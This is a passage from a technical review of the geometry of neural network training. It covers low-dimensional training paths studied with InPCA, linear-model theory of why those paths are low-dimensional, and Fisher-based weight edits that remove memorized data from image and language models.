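| Confident in the second class | 0.01 and 0.99 | −0.635 | −0.128 |

The distance from ignorance to either confident model is 0.256, and the distance between the confident models is 1.614. If these were squared lengths in Euclidean space, the three models would form a triangle with sides of 0.51, 0.51 and 1.27, which is impossible because the two short sides add up to less than the long one. The eigenvalues are 0.807 and −0.099. Separation along the axis with the negative eigenvalue reduces the distance, so the squared length from ignorance to either confident model is 0.635² − 0.384² = 0.256.

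Physicists call such an axis time-like because time and space enter the distance formula of special relativity with opposite signs. Using all the axes reproduces every distance exactly, but two points can look far apart in the picture and still be close. In Mao and colleagues' plots, some well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from truth although they are actually less than 0.2 away.

A measure called explained stress describes how much of the table of centred distances a few axes preserve:

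explained stress = 1 − √(sum of squared eigenvalues left out / sum of all squared eigenvalues)

In the example, the first axis alone explains 88%. This measure differs from the explained variance of ordinary PCA, which adds up the eigenvalues themselves.

### More than two thousand training runs

The main experiment used six kinds of network on CIFAR-10. AllCNN and ConvMixer are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The two residual networks are also convolutional and have connections that skip layers. The vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

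| Network | Weights | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 million | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| AllCNN | 0.4 million | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Small residual | 0.3 million | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Large residual | 43.9 million | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer | 0.6 million | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Vision transformer | 9.5 million | 0.3% | 32.7% |

For each kind of network, Mao and colleagues varied the optimizer, the batch size and the random starting weights. The optimizers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also trained with and without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and with and without random cropping and flipping of the images. They recorded each run at about 70 points, more often at the start, when networks change fastest.

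They began with 3,120 configurations and kept 2,296, which produced 151,407 saved models. The runs they dropped had numerical errors or failed to train, and were more often vision transformers and large residual networks. The results therefore describe only successful training. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, produced 792 saved models from two residual networks and a vision transformer.

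| Predictions compared | Explained stress, 3 axes | Explained stress, 50 axes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 84% | 96% |

Three axes out of a possible 450,000 preserve most of the structure in the CIFAR-10 training predictions. The eigenvalues spread over a large range, and Mao and colleagues call the training manifold hyper-ribbon-like. The resemblance is only in shape, because these eigenvalues describe the spread of the models reached during training, whereas the hyper-ribbon of a sloppy model describes everything the model can predict.

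The low dimensionality of the paths doesn't depend on InPCA. Ordinary PCA on the same probabilities explained 91% of the variance in three dimensions for training images and 86% for test images, although it distorted the distances between paths. InPCA using only 50 of the training images also preserved most of the distances.

### What separates one path from another

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing them after the same number of updates would make a fast run and a slow run look different even if they followed the same path. Mao and colleagues instead compared them at equal "progress". To measure a network's progress, they found the point nearest to it on the geodesic from ignorance to truth, then calculated how far along the geodesic that point lies, from 0 to 1.

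Along the geodesic, a network would become more confident about every image at the same rate, so the correct class would have the highest probability from the first moment and the training error would always be zero. In ordinary training runs, networks learn some images earlier than others, so their paths all bend away from the geodesic in a similar way.

The paths differ most by architecture. The convolutional networks form one group, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers form another. The optimizer and batch size have the next largest effect, while weight decay and the details of the learning rate matter little. On the test images, the architectures are further apart, but networks with the same architecture still tend to misclassify the same images.

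The large residual network follows nearly the same path as the small one, although it has about 150 times as many weights. After the same number of updates, the large network is further along the path, and it reaches a lower test error. Mao and colleagues suggest that better training methods might therefore bring small networks up to the accuracy of large ones. The shared path is only weak evidence for this, because the small network might lack the capacity to go further along the test path.

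Networks that share a manifold still follow different paths, which are close together for a space of 450,000 dimensions but easy to tell apart. Within the convolutional group, networks at equal progress are typically separated by a Bhattacharyya distance of about 0.1, compared with 1.15 from ignorance to truth. Because Bhattacharyya distances behave like squared lengths, this gap is closer to 30% of the full length than to the 9% obtained by dividing the two distances. Runs that differ only in their starting weights lie about 0.05 from their average, or roughly 20% of the full length.

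### Networks that leave the manifold

Some networks follow paths far from the rest. Mao and colleagues examined saved models whose distance from truth was greater than 2, which means a loss above 4. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.3, so these networks assigned high probability to many wrong answers.

About 55% of such models were trained with Adam, and most of those came from later in training. Another 35% came from early in training with large batches and one of the two kinds of SGD. None were AllCNN networks. Mao and colleagues speculate that Adam's excursions could be related to its poorer test accuracy on images, but they didn't test this.

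The excursions are often temporary. About 1,500 saved models, from 370 runs, had moved away from ignorance while still misclassifying 90% of the images, but more than half of the networks involved later reached zero training error. Successful training therefore usually follows the main manifold, though a network can leave it and return.

### Random walks also look low-dimensional

A low-dimensional picture can mislead even when the calculation is correct. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Every step goes in a new direction, so the walk has no preferred plane. Yet they proved that for a long walk, the kth principal component holds a fraction

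6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first component holds about 60%, the first two about 80% and the first three 83%.

This happens because positions close together in time share most of their steps. The largest differences are between early and late positions, and the first component captures them. Later components are cosine waves in time that oscillate faster. Plotting the first two components against each other gives a smooth parabola, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of orderly learning.

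Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the path of a 50-layer residual network's weights during training on ImageNet. The variances of the principal components matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger. A steady drift in one direction would explain this difference.

The same eigenvalues give a single random walk an explained stress of about 92% in three dimensions, higher than the 76% for the CIFAR-10 networks. A high percentage for one training run is therefore not evidence that learning is simple.

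If 2,296 independent random walks started from the same point, each would move in different directions, and three components would hold only about 0.1% of the total variance. The null case therefore undermines conclusions drawn from a single path, but it doesn't explain the similarity between separate runs.

Shared endpoints explain some of that similarity. Ordinary runs all start near ignorance, and on training images the successful ones finish near truth, so any set of such runs would vary along the line between the two. But independent detours would point in thousands of different directions, so the common bend away from the geodesic is better evidence of similarity between the paths than the percentage of explained stress.

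### The weights do not share a subspace

Networks with different architectures have different weights, so their paths can't be compared in a common weight space. Mao and colleagues could compare runs with the same architecture and settings but different starting weights. No small set of principal components explained these paths. The variance explained by the leading components fell in proportion to the number of starting points, as it would for independent random walks.

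Swapping a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change its predictions. Two training runs can therefore have different weights while their predictions agree, partly because their hidden units may be arranged in different orders. Even if the weights moved within a flat, low-dimensional subspace, the predictions might not, because the direction in which a given weight change moves the predictions depends on the current weights.

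The connection with the Hessian outliers of the previous section is limited, because their eigenvectors are directions in one network's weight space and can't show that separate runs will make similar predictions.

### Starting from the wrong answers

Mao and colleagues moved the networks' common starting point to separate its effect from other causes. They gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, trained AllCNN networks towards those labels, and then switched to the correct ones. They repeated this with three sets of random labels and ten sets of initial weights.

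The direct route from a random labelling to truth stays at least about 0.84 away from ignorance. The networks instead came within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance. Most then joined the usual path, typically within three passes through the data, and came within 0.15 of networks that had started near ignorance. Three axes explained more than 87% of the stress.

This is the best evidence in the study that the training process itself draws networks towards a common route, but it covers only one architecture and one optimizer. The agreement was also weaker on test images, where the retrained networks left the main manifold late in training and finished with higher errors. The paths towards random labels were low-dimensional too, so labels don't need to contain a learnable pattern for the paths to be low-dimensional. Mao and colleagues suspect that the uneven spectra of typical data and the fact that networks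 usually start near ignorance both contribute to the low dimensionality, and they tested both with synthetic data.

### Four points that reproduce the picture

Three axes can be hard to interpret, so Mao and colleagues tried to build them from points with a clear meaning. They used four points, which define at most three axes: ignorance, truth and two averages of the networks' predictions, one from early in training and one from late. For the full collection, they centred these averages on progress of 0.2 and 0.8 and excluded outlying models.

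When they placed all the remaining models on these axes, the arrangement closely matched the original and preserved the distances between models about as well as the original's first eight axes did.

On this account, one axis represents the move from ignorance to truth, and the other two the direction in which the paths leave ignorance and the direction from which they reach truth. Mao and colleagues propose that networks fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last, which would give all the paths a similar bend.

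Some of the agreement is expected, because the two intermediate points are averages of the same networks they are meant to describe. But two averages could not have represented all the paths if the paths had diverged widely. The test therefore supports a compact description of the shared path, but it provides no independent evidence for why networks share it.

### Networks trained for different tasks

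All of these runs eventually trained networks toward the same labels. In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks on six different tasks made from ImageNet classes, such as dogs, vertebrates or a random third of all the classes.

A network trained only on dogs has no output for cars, so the researchers used a procedure called imprinting to place all the networks in one prediction space. It keeps everything up to a network's last hidden layer, averages that layer's activity over the images of each ImageNet class, and uses the averages as the weights of a new output layer. This takes much less work than training a new output layer for every saved model.

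Three axes explained 80% of the stress among 2,430 points, of which 1,830 were saved models and 600 were points on the average path for each task. A network trained on the 118 dog classes moved 63% as far towards the truth for all of ImageNet as a network trained on all of ImageNet. A network trained on 333 randomly chosen classes moved 92% as far. Related tasks also had similar paths, with those for dogs, birds and reptiles closer to one another than to the path for invertebrates.

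These percentages measure progress, not accuracy. The two are closely related on CIFAR-10, but Mao and colleagues show that they can diverge when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a network that gives all its probability to one class for each image could have a progress of 1 while misclassifying 96% of the images. Imprinting also uses the correct labels for every class, so part of the progress may come from the new output layer rather than the original training.

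Changing the training method had more varied effects. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, its path looked similar to that of ordinary training, but the gap between the two paths was about 20 times the spread among runs that differed only in their starting weights.

Not every training method produces a short, simple path. The clearest exception was episodic meta-learning, which prepares a network to learn new classes from a few examples. When each training step involved only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the path was about 40 times as long as in ordinary training, and three axes explained only 41% of the stress. With five classes per step, the path was close to the ordinary one.

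### Predictions shared across language models

Language models are harder to place in one prediction space because they divide text into different sets of tokens. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, got around this by comparing relationships within each model. Each of ten models predicted the next token after the same 200 pieces of text. For every pair of texts, Picozzi measured the distance between the two predictions with the Fisher-Rao distance, which is based on the same overlap as the Bhattacharyya distance:

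distance = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ pⱼ)

This gives 19,900 distances per model. Picozzi then checked whether ranking the pairs of texts from closest to farthest gave the same order across models.

The models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text. The average rank correlation for outputs was 0.88, where 1 means identical order. For activations, the signals inside the network, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. Removing the influence of similar spelling, or of simple word-sequence statistics, left at least 98% of the agreement between outputs.

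The gap between outputs and activations is partly due to how each is measured. Some changes to a hidden layer are undone by the next layer, like those behind the flat directions in the previous section. These changes alter the distances between activations but not between outputs.

Picozzi's metric is defined on outputs, but the study also carries it back to activations using the matrix JᵀHJ, where H is the Fisher matrix for changes in the final hidden layer and J describes how that layer responds to changes in an earlier one. For small changes in activations, this matrix accurately predicted the change in outputs, with a median ratio of measured to predicted change of 1.000 across 99 tests. Neither H nor JᵀHJ is the Fisher matrix of the weights, so the study provides no evidence about which combinations of weights are stiff or sloppy.

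From the second to the eightieth, the eigenvalues of H fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. This power law also differs from the pattern in a sloppy model, whose eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

To find out where the shared geometry comes from, Picozzi trained small networks on eight pairs of artificial languages with known probabilities. Switching to the other language in a pair changed the distances between predictions almost exactly as the known probabilities required, while switching the architecture hardly changed them. This is clear causal evidence that the data can determine the output geometry, although the result is close to a mathematical necessity, because two networks that both predict a language accurately must give similar predictions. Picozzi derives a limit on how far their geometries can differ.

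Real language models are not that accurate, and their predictions for a particular text can differ considerably. For pairs of models with the same tokens, the typical distance between the square roots of their probabilities was 0.30 to 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.41. Their rankings of the text pairs still had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the comparisons use finished models, so they do not show whether language models also follow similar paths during training.

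## Why training paths are low-dimensional: synthetic data and linear models

A deep network can fit even random labels, so its model manifold is not a hyper-ribbon. Yet about 50 dimensions are enough to describe the part of the manifold that networks visit in training. The smoothness bounds can't explain this, because they apply to models that can't produce varied predictions.

In 2025, Mao and colleagues argued that training paths are low-dimensional because of the task rather than the model. A sum of decaying exponentials can't produce a curve that wiggles, whatever positive rates are chosen. A deep network could make wildly different predictions, but ordinary training on ordinary data doesn't lead it to them. The task here includes the inputs, the labels and the starting point. Each might be responsible, and separating their effects takes controlled experiments.

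### Networks trained on artificial data

In their 2023 study, Mao and colleagues trained networks on synthetic inputs, each a list of 200 independent Gaussian numbers, with the variance of the ith number proportional to exp(−ci). With c = 0.5 the data are sloppy, meaning that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix decay geometrically. The first ten numbers carry 99% of the variance. With c = 0.001 the data are effectively non-sloppy, because the largest variance is only 1.2 times the smallest.

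A "teacher" network with random weights sorted 5,000 training inputs into five classes, and "student" networks learned to reproduce its labels. The students had one or two hidden layers. Training both kinds with every combination of two optimizers, two batch sizes, two weight-decay settings and ten sets of initial weights gave 160 configurations.

Some students began near ignorance, as usual, while others began at ten widely separated points. These points came from leaving out the standard scaling of the initial weights, which made the untrained networks almost certain of one class for each input.

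| Where the students started | Explained stress in ten dimensions |
|---|---|
| Near ignorance | 87% |
| At ten separate points | 85% |

These percentages apply to both sloppy and non-sloppy data, so sloppy inputs are not necessary for low-dimensional paths, at least in small networks like these. For students with a common start, the explained stress was even slightly lower with the sloppier data. For students starting near ignorance, the paper's appendix gives 99% instead of 87%, without explanation.

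The kind of data made more difference when the students started far apart. The paths soon merged on sloppy data but stayed more separate on non-sloppy data, so the first three axes captured more of the stress on sloppy data. Adding more axes removed this gap. Students with different architectures were also easier to tell apart on non-sloppy data.

The paths as a whole were low-dimensional, but a snapshot of 200 runs from separate starts was not, either at the beginning or after 0.5% of the training. The 2025 paper cites the earlier experiments as showing that paths from distant starts are not low-dimensional, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 85% in ten dimensions.

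### How a linear model learns

Linear models are simple enough to show where these patterns could come from. Suppose there are n training examples, each a list of d inputs x, and the model predicts w·x. Put the inputs in the rows of a matrix X, the targets in a list y and the errors in a list r = Xw − y. Gradient descent on the squared error, with step size a, changes the weights by −aXᵀr/n at each step. This changes the errors by −aXXᵀr/n, so with K = XXᵀ/n,

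r(t) = (I − aK)ᵗ r(0)

Each entry of K measures how similar two training examples are, and K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the examples. At every step, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − aλ, whatever happens to the other patterns. Three patterns with a step size of 0.5 show how different the speeds can be:

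| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Error left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

If the model has more weights than examples and K has no zero eigenvalue, the model can fit any list of targets exactly, so the model manifold is the whole of prediction space. But training follows one particular curve through that space, fitting the patterns with large eigenvalues before it makes much progress on the rest.

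The equation may also explain why non-sloppy data gave low-dimensional paths. If all the eigenvalues are equal, all the errors shrink at the same rate, and the model moves in a straight line from its starting point to the truth. Runs with a common start follow the same line, so their paths span only one dimension. Runs from ten separate starts follow ten lines that meet only at the truth, and these can span ten dimensions.

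With sloppy data, the model corrects different errors at different times, so the path from a common start bends and takes up more than one dimension. But random initial weights then change the predictions mainly in patterns with large eigenvalues. The model corrects these first, which removes most of the difference between two runs early in training. This is only a plausible account of the student networks' behaviour, because they were not linear.

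### Two sources of variation

Mao and colleagues used the error equation to calculate the shape of the training manifold. They assumed that the targets come from unknown true weights with standard deviation σ\*, and that each run begins with random weights of standard deviation σ_w. For a large number of runs, the covariance matrix of all the points on all the paths over T steps is

P = P_target + P_start − P_mean

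P_target = (1/T) Σₜ (I − aK)ᵗ yyᵀ (I − aK)ᵗ

P_start = (σ_w²/T) Σₜ (I − aK)ᵗ XXᵀ (I − aK)ᵗ

The last term, P_mean, comes from subtracting the average point. It has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which becomes small when training is long.

P_target describes the path of a model whose weights all start at zero. Along this path, every pattern of error is a decaying exponential in training time. Exponentials with similar rates are hard to tell apart, which is also why a mixture of radioactive substances is sloppy. The eigenvalues of P_target therefore fall quickly. If κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of K to the smallest, the eigenvalue in position 2i + 1 is less than 4ρ⁻²ⁱ times the largest, where

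ρ = exp[π² / (2 ln(8κ − 4))]

For κ = 1,000,000, the 21st eigenvalue is at most 0.8% of the largest. In the researchers' calculations, the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast as this limit requires.

The limit gets weaker as κ grows, so sloppier data allow P_target to spread over more dimensions. It doesn't depend on the training time or the targets, so it applies even to random labels. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks trained on random labels also follow low-dimensional paths, and it weakens the idea that the labels make the task limited.

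P_start describes how runs with different initial weights spread around that path. The next table gives its variance in each of the example's three patterns, relative to its variance in the fastest pattern.

| Points included | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.1 | Eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start only | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| First 10 steps | 1 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| First 100 steps | 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
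| First 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

At the start of training, the spread between runs reflects the sloppiness of the data. The runs soon converge on the pattern learned fastest but still differ on the slower ones, so the spread becomes more even across directions and fills more dimensions.

How much this matters depends on the size of the initial weights. If they are all zero, the three principal components of a typical 100-step path hold 80%, 20% and 0.1% of the variance. If they are as large as the true weights, the shares become 57%, 30% and 13%. In general, P_target dominates the largest eigenvalues of the total, and P_start dominates the smallest.

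### When to expect a hyper-ribbon

Three quantities therefore control the shape: the slope c of the data's eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, the ratio σ\*/σ_w of the true weights to the initial ones, and the number of steps T. Mao and colleagues varied all three and counted how many dimensions account for 95% of the variance.

A large ratio most reliably produces a hyper-ribbon. When the ratio is above about 9, fewer than three dimensions are enough across a continuous region. At lower ratios, the shape depends much more on the other two controls. With a small slope and large initial weights, the runs begin in very different places and the manifold is high-dimensional however long they train.

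When the slope c is steeper, training can run for more steps T before the manifold becomes high-dimensional, and the boundary lies roughly where log T is proportional to c. Initial differences fill about ln(2aT)/c dimensions before their variance drops away. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this is about 14 dimensions after 1,000 steps and 28 after a million. If the slope doubles, the number of steps needed to reach the same dimension is therefore squared. Short training on very sloppy data also gives a low-dimensional manifold, but partly because the models haven't yet learned much.

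Mao and colleagues place most of the 2023 experiments in the region where σ\*/σ_w is large. This is reasonable because standard initial weights put networks close to ignorance and far from the truth. But a deep network has no single set of true weights, so σ\*/σ_w can't be determined for it and the match is only qualitative.

### Kernels and noisy training

The same equation applies to kernel machines, which make nonlinear predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. A fixed function k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and K then has entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. The eigenvalues of K can decay geometrically even when the inputs aren't sloppy. For example, they decay exponentially for Gaussian inputs when k falls off quickly with distance.

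If each architecture behaves roughly like a kernel machine with its own K, the eigenvalues of the combined paths of M architectures still decay, but the guaranteed decay is M times slower. Six unrelated kernels could therefore fill about six times as many dimensions as one. To produce a shared path as narrow as the one in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the kernels would have to be similar in the ways that matter for the task, and this argument doesn't show that they are.

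Mao and colleagues suggest that the training paths of several architectures can be low-dimensional only if all their kernels have quickly decaying eigenvalues. Their own equation gives a counterexample, because if each kernel's eigenvalues are all equal, every run from a common start follows the same straight line.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. This noise adds a term proportional to a/ℓ to the upper bound on the leading eigenvalues, where a is the step size and ℓ is the batch size, so larger steps and smaller batches allow the training paths to spread over more dimensions. The calculation assumes that the strength of the noise is constant. In a linear model that can fit every example, the noise actually shrinks as the errors do, so the calculation probably overstates the spread late in training.

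Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied what constant noise can do in weight space, using a random walk in a high-dimensional, bowl-shaped landscape. The walk moves away from its starting point until the pull of the bowl balances the noise, then wanders indefinitely at a fixed distance from the minimum.

Mao and colleagues model weight decay by adding a constant to every eigenvalue of K, which would make all the errors shrink to zero faster. But weight decay also pulls the weights away from an exact fit, so some error remains however long training lasts. Their equation for r omits this remaining error.

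### Sloppy data outside the laboratory

The theory assumes that the eigenvalues of K decay geometrically. This roughly holds for the photographs, text and bird recordings that Mao and colleagues examined, except for a sharp initial drop. The text result partly reflects a trained network, because the language model BERT had converted the passages into numbers.

In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found the same shape in other image datasets. In many of them, the largest eigenvalue is more than a million times the smallest. In CIFAR-10, five of the 3,072 directions in pixel space account for 90% of the variance.

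They also tested which directions networks use. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance, when the researchers removed the coarse detail from the test images. Networks trained only on a band of fine detail, which people can't recognise, reached 65%. The fine detail contains enough information to classify most images, but ordinary training makes little use of it. A linear model would behave similarly, because it learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. The networks trained on ordinary photographs may also have failed because the filtered images looked unfamiliar.

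Geometric decay is only an approximation. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) studied five image datasets, including CIFAR-10. From about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, the bulk of each spectrum followed a power law, with the ith eigenvalue proportional to i raised to a power between −1 and −1.5. A tail of smaller eigenvalues came after the bulk. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) lists power-law spectra in other kinds of data, including recordings of brain cells and protein sequences.

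The form of the eigenvalue decay affects how the training manifold grows. With geometric decay and c = 0.5, training ten times as long lets a linear model learn about five more patterns. If the eigenvalues instead fall as i^(−1.25), close to what Levi and Oz found for a dataset of clothing images, the model learns about six times as many patterns as it had before. Differences between initial weights could then fill many more dimensions in a long run. The limit on P_target still holds because it depends only on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

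Data may be sloppy because the system that generates them is sloppy. Transtrum and colleagues point out that if each experiment samples different values of such a system's parameters, the measurements lie on a hyper-ribbon, so a few principal components describe them well. This explanation is convincing for measurements such as gene activity under different conditions. It is harder to apply to photographs, because nobody has written down the model that produced them.

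### From linear models to deep networks

Mao and colleagues studied linear models because linear classifiers and deep networks followed similar training paths when plotted together using InPCA, although the linear classifiers never fitted the data perfectly. They trained the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, some on raw pixels and some on the output of a scattering transform, which applies a fixed set of filters to each image.

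They then built the axes from the linear models alone and placed the deep networks on them. Two axes built from all the models explain about 71% of the stress. The linear axes explained nearly as much for the whole collection, but less for the deep networks alone. Some agreement is inevitable because all the models move from ignorance towards the truth, but axes that did not capture the bend in the deep networks' paths would have fitted those paths poorly.

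The theory's most important omission is feature learning. In a linear model or a kernel machine, K is fixed before training begins, so the patterns of error and the rates at which they shrink never change. The corresponding matrix for a deep network is JJᵀ/n, where J holds the rates at which the network's predictions change with its weights. As the hidden layers learn to detect useful features, J changes, the patterns rotate, and a pattern that shrank slowly at first can begin to shrink quickly.

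*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) goes a step beyond linear models by analyzing two-layer nonlinear networks theoretically. In experiments on deeper fully connected networks, most of the change in each layer's weights stayed within a low-dimensional subspace that depended partly on the initial weights. Smaller networks restricted to such subspaces performed almost as well as the originals. These results concern weights rather than predictions, and because the subspaces depend on the initial weights, the results don't explain why separate runs make similar predictions.

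The linear theory also uses squared error, whereas the classifiers in the experiments used cross-entropy, whose gradient depends on the network's current confidence. The theory describes predictions only for the training examples. To cover test images, where architectures differ most, it would also need to describe how each architecture generalizes.

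## What happens when networks are edited along stiff and sloppy directions

A sloppy direction may still matter to a trained network, because moving the weights further along it can have a different effect, and an average over inputs can hide a large effect on a few of them. Researchers test this by removing the part of the network's weights that lies along sloppy directions and measuring what the network can still do.

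### Removing the sloppy part of a layer

The edit usually works on one layer at a time. The researcher computes the Fisher matrix for that layer's weights w and orders its eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on from stiffest to sloppiest. The edited layer keeps only the components of w along the first k of them:

w_edited = (u₁·w)u₁ + (u₂·w)u₂ + … + (uₖ·w)uₖ

The researcher then measures accuracy again for different values of k.

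A model with two weights shows what such an edit can remove. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1 and the noise is 1. The feature x₁ equals 1 in all 1,000 training inputs, while x₂ equals 1 in one input and 0 in the rest. The Fisher eigenvalues are about 1 and 0.001, and the sloppy direction is almost exactly w₂. Removing the weights' component along that direction changes 999 predictions by about 0.001 and the remaining one by about 1.

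The Fisher matrix of a dataset is the average of the matrices for its individual inputs. Suppose every input uses the feature weighted by w₁, but only one input also uses the feature weighted by w₂. Averaging preserves the contribution of w₁ but divides that of w₂ by the number of inputs, even though both weights are equally important for the one input that uses both features. A direction can therefore be sloppy for the dataset as a whole but still strongly affect the network's output for one input.

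### Recitation and reasoning in a language model

If networks store memorized examples in this way, removing sloppy directions should erase them and leave more general abilities intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. OLMo-2's training text is public, so they could find passages the model had memorized. They gave it 64 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly.

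The exact Fisher matrix of one layer is too large to compute for this model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the list of signals entering the layer, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the list of gradients at its output. The eigenvalues of G ⊗ A are the products of each eigenvalue of G with each eigenvalue of A, and they approximate the Fisher eigenvalues. In three of the model's 32 layers, Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the largest products, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

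They compared the edit with two others. Balanced Subnet uses examples of the text it should suppress to learn which weights to switch off. The singular-value edit discards the smallest components of a weight matrix without using any data.

| Measure | Original model | K-FAC edit | Singular-value edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
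| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed most of the quotations, although it was designed without them. But the singular-value edit did almost as well, so these results are only weak evidence that Fisher directions are special. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter version of the model, which still recited 28% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 40% after the singular-value edit. The rise in perplexity shows that the discarded components had also helped the model predict ordinary text.

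Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The model retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, much better than rare ones. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

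Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or computed it with precise machinery that few other tasks use, since either could produce directions that are sloppy on average. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from their employer, Goodfire, they acknowledge that the edit can be heavy-handed.

### A network that memorized noise

In a language model, memorization is hard to separate from general skill. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, distinguished the two clearly by adding 500 images of random noise, each with a random label, to the CIFAR-10 training set. No general rule connects these images to their labels, so a network can only memorize them. They trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, until it classified every training image as labelled.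 Its layers were small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly.

In the first layer, about 45 directions, roughly a tenth of the layer's 432 weights in the standard design, were enough for near-maximum accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, including new ones. With the same 45 directions, the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their trained labels. Guessing would match 10% of the labels, so the edit removed most, but not all, of the memorization.

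In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images instead rose together as k increased, and the top 5% or so of the directions held nearly all the useful information. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that by this stage the network represents both kinds of image in the same way, so an edit can no longer affect them differently.

They also checked the averaging explanation. For each eigenvector, they calculated how evenly the training images contribute to its eigenvalue, using a measure that is 1 if all n images contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. In the first layer, this measure fell about tenfold from the stiffest directions to the sloppiest. Photographs dominated the stiffest directions and noise images dominated the sloppiest, as the explanation predicts.

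But the noise images share some directions with one another that hardly matter for photographs. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine stiffest directions of a single noise image's Fisher matrix, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 76%, while accuracy on new photographs fell by only about one percentage point.

These edits change the weights a lot, whereas the Fisher matrix describes only small changes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the hyper-ribbon might explain why such large edits can change the predictions only slightly, but they don't test this.

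### The choice of images changes the stiff directions

Mislabelled photographs are a harder test because they contain the same general features as correctly labelled ones. Bernstein and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained the network to reproduce all the labels. They then computed the Fisher matrix twice, once from correctly labelled images only and once from a sample of the whole training set.

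For a convolutional layer near the end of the network, the first version separated ordinary photographs from mislabelled ones well. With only the stiffest directions, the network reached high accuracy on ordinary photographs before it reproduced the wrong labels, and it often gave mislabelled photographs their true class. The second version separated them less clearly. When the researchers edited all the layers together, only the first version still separated them.

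The formula for the Fisher matrix uses only the images and the network's own probabilities, not the labels, so the difference comes entirely from which images are in the average. A network has no single set of stiff directions, because they depend on the images used. Similarly, in experimental design, new measurements can turn a sloppy combination of parameters into a well-determined one. Using the cleaner version on real data would require first knowing which labels were wrong.

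The averaging explanation also fits this case less well. Correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed to the first layer's eigenvalues in the same proportion from stiff to sloppy, so the mislabelled images were not concentrated at the sloppy end.

The edit can still remove memorization when the memorized labels are wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% random labels, then edited its first and last blocks. Before the edit, the model gave 82% of the mislabelled images their memorized label and classified 11% correctly. After the edit, those shares were 3.5% and 67%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. A singular-value edit removed just as much memorization, but the model then classified only 59% of the mislabelled images correctly. This comparison is better evidence for the Fisher directions than the results for the larger language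 model.

### When removing directions improves a model

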